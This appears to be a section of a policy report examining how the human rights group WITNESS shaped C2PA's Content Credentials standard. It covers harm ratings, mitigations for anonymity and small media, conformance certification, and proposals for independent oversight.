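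An instruction not to train AI on a picture does not need to identify who made it, as a royalty payment would, and it does not have to depend on C2PA. CEPIC (2026), which represents hundreds of picture libraries and agencies, wants more effective opt-outs from AI training. In its comments to the EU's AI Office, it asks for recognition of IPTC metadata, the descriptive fields that agencies already embed in photographs. Those fields are easy to strip or alter, but if the Commission accepts them alongside other methods, a photographer who avoids Content Credentials for her safety could still opt out.

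## What did WITNESS's work inside C2PA change?

C2PA's assessment of harms covers most of the dangers described so far, largely because WITNESS led the work on it. WITNESS joined when the coalition formed in 2021 and has since worked on the standard while criticising it in public. Agreement between C2PA's assessment and WITNESS's reports about a danger is weak confirmation, since WITNESS led both.

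### Why WITNESS joined

WITNESS has worked for more than thirty years with people who film human rights abuses. Since 2012 it has worked with the Guardian Project on tools such as ProofMode, an app that helps people capture footage others can later verify. In 2019, WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* set out fourteen problems for the designers of such tools to consider early.

ProofMode was a niche tool that people chose to use, but WITNESS worried about what would happen once companies, governments and platforms promoted similar technology to everyone. In *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020), WITNESS asked how anyone could track edits "at scale" without harming freedom of expression. WITNESS had contributed to the white paper itself, which helped lead to C2PA.

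In December 2021, Sam Gregory, now WITNESS's executive director, and a colleague said they wanted credentials to be optional, to work without requiring anyone's identity and to leave users in control of their privacy. They also wanted to stop credentials from becoming a legal or practical condition of being trusted online. C2PA could meet much of the first three aims by writing a suitable specification, but keeping credentials from becoming a condition of trust depended on governments, platforms and employers.

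### The principles and the task force

*Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) describes how WITNESS first used its early seat to help draft C2PA's Guiding Principles. (Castellanos Rivadeneira is the Jacobo Castellanos who led the 2026 surveillance report.) The principles rule out compulsory identity and require the specifications to let creators, editors and publishers remove sensitive information, provided that later participants learn of the removal. *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, by Castellanos Rivadeneira, also quotes a principle that tools should be accessible to people whose internet is limited or expensive.

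The principles helped WITNESS in technical arguments. If a proposed feature threatened privacy, WITNESS could cite a commitment the members had already endorsed instead of persuading them again that privacy mattered.

WITNESS also pressed C2PA to create the Threats and Harms Task Force, which WITNESS co-chairs. The group looks for security weaknesses and studies how the standard could hurt people, either through misuse or as an unintended result of ordinary use.

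Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory do not name any technical feature that C2PA changed or rejected because of WITNESS's work. In 2021 Gregory and his colleague reported that the design had addressed "a significant number of areas of potential concern", but did not list them. WITNESS's influence on C2PA's procedures is therefore easier to establish than its influence on the technology.

### How C2PA assessed the harms

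The Task Force adapted two existing methods: Microsoft's Harms Modeling Framework and a human rights due diligence assessment from BSR, a sustainable-business organisation. C2PA divides the work into three phases, which the group can return to in any order:

1. Establish what the standard is for, who will use it and who else it will affect.
2. List the ways its use, misuse or abuse could hurt people, and rate each one.
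3. Propose actions to prevent or reduce the harms.

Before version 1.0, the group sought comments from people outside the coalition, especially those who might be harmed by the technology and are seldom consulted by designers. WITNESS later held regional consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok.

The assessment has four categories of harm: denial of consequential services (including lost work and opportunities), infringement of human rights, erosion of social and democratic structures, and physical harm or emotional distress. WITNESS counts 38 harms. The June 2024 table of mitigations from C2PA (2024) also lists 38, but the accompanying table of ratings has only 34. The four unrated harms are certification schemes that keep out newcomers, AI tools that put users' sign-in details into credentials, compulsory government certification of AI models, and the use of people's files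 as training data.

C2PA (2024) gives each of the other harms five ratings. A selection appears below.

| Potential harm | Severity | Scale | Likelihood | Frequency | Disproportionate impact on vulnerable groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer options for anonymity and pseudonymity | High | Moderate to high | High | Moderate to high | High |
| A two-tier trust system among news media | High | High | High | High | High |
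| Genuine files discredited for lacking credentials | High | High | High | High | High |
| Tracking of viewers through data stored online | Moderate | High | High | High | High |
| Laws that force journalists to identify themselves, or misuse of repositories against free expression | High | High | Moderate | High | High |
| Repositories used to enforce restrictive speech laws | High | Moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate | High |

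C2PA rates seven of the 34 harms high on every measure, and none of the seven is mainly about privacy. They concern people who lack suitable devices, communities and small media that lose credibility, too much trust in technical signals, and people who cannot contest a wrong result. By these ratings, exclusion is a somewhat more serious problem than surveillance, which WITNESS put in the title of its 2026 report.

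The ratings are expert judgements, which C2PA says the Task Force reached through "an internal process" informed by specialists in the coalition and WITNESS's earlier research. The supporting evidence comes mostly from other technologies. For the loss of anonymity, C2PA cites earlier accidental releases of metadata, and Castellanos Rivadeneira's slides name the software entrepreneur John McAfee as the most famous case. Such precedents make the harm plausible but cannot establish how often Content Credentials will cause it.

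C2PA expected the likelihoods to become clearer once companies had built the standard into products. Yet the ratings attached to version 2.4 (April 2026) still date from June 2024.

The rating for repositories and speech laws looks low beside WITNESS's 2026 report, which puts regulatory misuse first among three pathways to harm, ahead of "architectural capture" and "implementation failures". This is partly because the 2024 rating covers a government's use of repositories, whereas WITNESS's 2026 argument covers any law that makes credentials or names compulsory. Laws that force journalists to identify themselves are closer to WITNESS's argument, and C2PA rated this harm as moderately likely.

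Circumstances have also changed, since the EU's and India's labelling rules took effect only in 2026. WITNESS now worries more about well-meaning regulators, whom C2PA's description of "bad actors" demanding data from repositories does not cover.

### From a rating to a rule

C2PA sorts its responses, which it calls due diligence actions, into three levels: changes to the specification, which can bind every product that complies with it; non-binding guidance for developers; and recommendations for further action, such as lobbying governments or supporting tools for people with few resources. C2PA published versions of these actions in December 2021 and June 2024, and comparing them shows where the assessment led to firmer action.

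Efforts to reduce language discrimination have had modest success. In the 2021 version, C2PA said it would add support for other languages in manifests after version 1.0. Version 1.3 made it possible to translate assertions so that more people could read a record in their own language, but developers may still choose not to provide translations.

C2PA went further on anonymity. In 2021 it relied on optional protections, such as pseudonymous signing and redaction. By 2024 it had a binding rule against explicit personal identifiers in the assertions it controls. But the rule does not prevent the harm in C2PA's own example, an activist who accidentally leaves her location in a file. The standard still permits location data, so she depends on developers following guidance to get her consent and show her a preview of what they will record. A manifest can also still include a name through CAWG's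 separate identity assertion.

Small media outlets ended up worse off. In 2021 C2PA offered self-signed certificates to community and independent outlets that could not obtain ordinary ones. In 2024 it dropped this option from the same entry and noted instead that their tools must be on a trust list "to be valid". C2PA described guidance on simple, affordable implementations as "being developed" in 2021 and used the same words two and a half years later. Version 2.0 thus strengthened protection against one highly rated harm, the loss of anonymity, but made another, the two-tier trust system, harder to avoid.

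C2PA's main protection regarding repositories is that it doesn't require anyone to store manifests remotely, or require operators who do to open them to public searches. This lets developers avoid the risk but doesn't restrict operators who accept it. C2PA's guidance asks operators to let creators opt in and delete their records. When governments demand the records, C2PA recommends taking account of local law and establishing "parallel compliance mechanisms", but it doesn't say who would run them.

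### Harmful products that follow the rules

In June 2025, Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory of WITNESS wrote that it was "still too early to tell" whether C2PA would prioritize the harms and mitigations that WITNESS had helped identify, especially when these conflicted with commercial pressures. They thought the user experience guidance could greatly strengthen privacy if companies followed it. But companies can ignore it or, worse, cite it as proof that they have already dealt with human rights.

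In September 2021, a C2PA contributor replied to Adrian Gropper on a web standards mailing list about the worry that the technology could harm individuals. The contributor referred him to the draft specification's section on harms and invited ideas for reducing the risks, which was reasonable while the standard was a draft. Once products are on sale, pointing to the harms assessment is a much weaker answer, because listing a danger does not remove it.

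WITNESS made a similar complaint about the EU's code of practice in July 2026. It warned that leaving the most meaningful safeguards optional would make the code easy for companies to sign and those safeguards harder for authorities to enforce.

Many standards bodies leave such problems to others once they have published a specification. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols, has the maxim "We are not the Protocol Police." After version 2.0, however, C2PA created the Conformance Program to set requirements for products and recognise those that pass, because its trust list depends on how certified products behave.

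WITNESS saw that a product could meet the technical requirements and still violate human rights or defeat the purpose of the standard. Software that attached a filmmaker's name by default might be an example. WITNESS therefore proposed an independent body that could examine harmful products and recommend penalties, including revoking their certificates.

The proposal sets out four principles for the body. Its findings must be able to trigger action within the Conformance Program. It must be independent of product makers, certificate authorities and C2PA itself. Its members must come from different regions and have different experiences. It must work under a public charter, with procedures that outsiders can examine and decisions that people can appeal.

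Such a body could put pressure on a careless company, because a product that lost its certificate could also lose its trusted status. But the penalty would work only if validators detected it, and Adobe's validator failed to detect that the Nikon camera's certificate had been revoked. Revocation could also hurt the product's honest users, who would have to find another tool to make trusted credentials. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory accept that formal oversight could be counterproductive in some cases.

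The body WITNESS proposes would have less power over governments, which can set up their own certificates and trust lists without C2PA. The proposal is therefore better suited to addressing bad product design than the regulatory misuse WITNESS now lists first.

### The 2026 proposals and C2PA's response

WITNESS's 2026 report contains a roadmap of red lines and governance mechanisms that WITNESS wants in place before harm occurs. At the launch in Geneva, its associate director, Mahsa Alimardani, gave the principle behind them: "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure." Castellanos argued there that new forms of governance might have more effect than any other measure, though people working on provenance spend the least time on them. According to Techdirt, the report also includes many suggestions for privacy-preserving tools.

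WITNESS does not rely on technical changes alone, for reasons its analysis of compulsory identity makes clear. In a passage that Techdirt reproduces, WITNESS points out that the infrastructure could not distinguish a government's demand for journalists' names from an identity requirement with a legitimate purpose. C2PA could prevent this misuse technically only by banning all identity assertions, which would also stop people from signing their names by choice. A narrower limit would have to come from law, or from an institution able to judge why somebody was demanding the names.

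C2PA has answered some of the wider criticism. In its white paper from autumn 2025, C2PA says its specifications are designed to meet "appropriate security and privacy requirements, as well as human rights considerations". This is an aim, and because the guidance is voluntary, whether products meet it depends largely on their makers. C2PA also explains how certificate authorities can join the trust list, which responds more directly to the World Privacy Forum's criticism of the lack of published criteria.

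WITNESS appears to have made less progress in securing independent oversight. In July 2026, about a year after the Conformance Program opened, it wrote that the mechanisms it considered necessary "do not fully exist yet". This suggests C2PA began certifying products before anyone had built the kind of outside check WITNESS wanted.

WITNESS continues to support provenance technology. In *Do We Need a Right to Reality?*, Castellanos and Santos (2026) include this technology among the efforts that "matter, but they are not enough", noting that most content still carries no provenance record.
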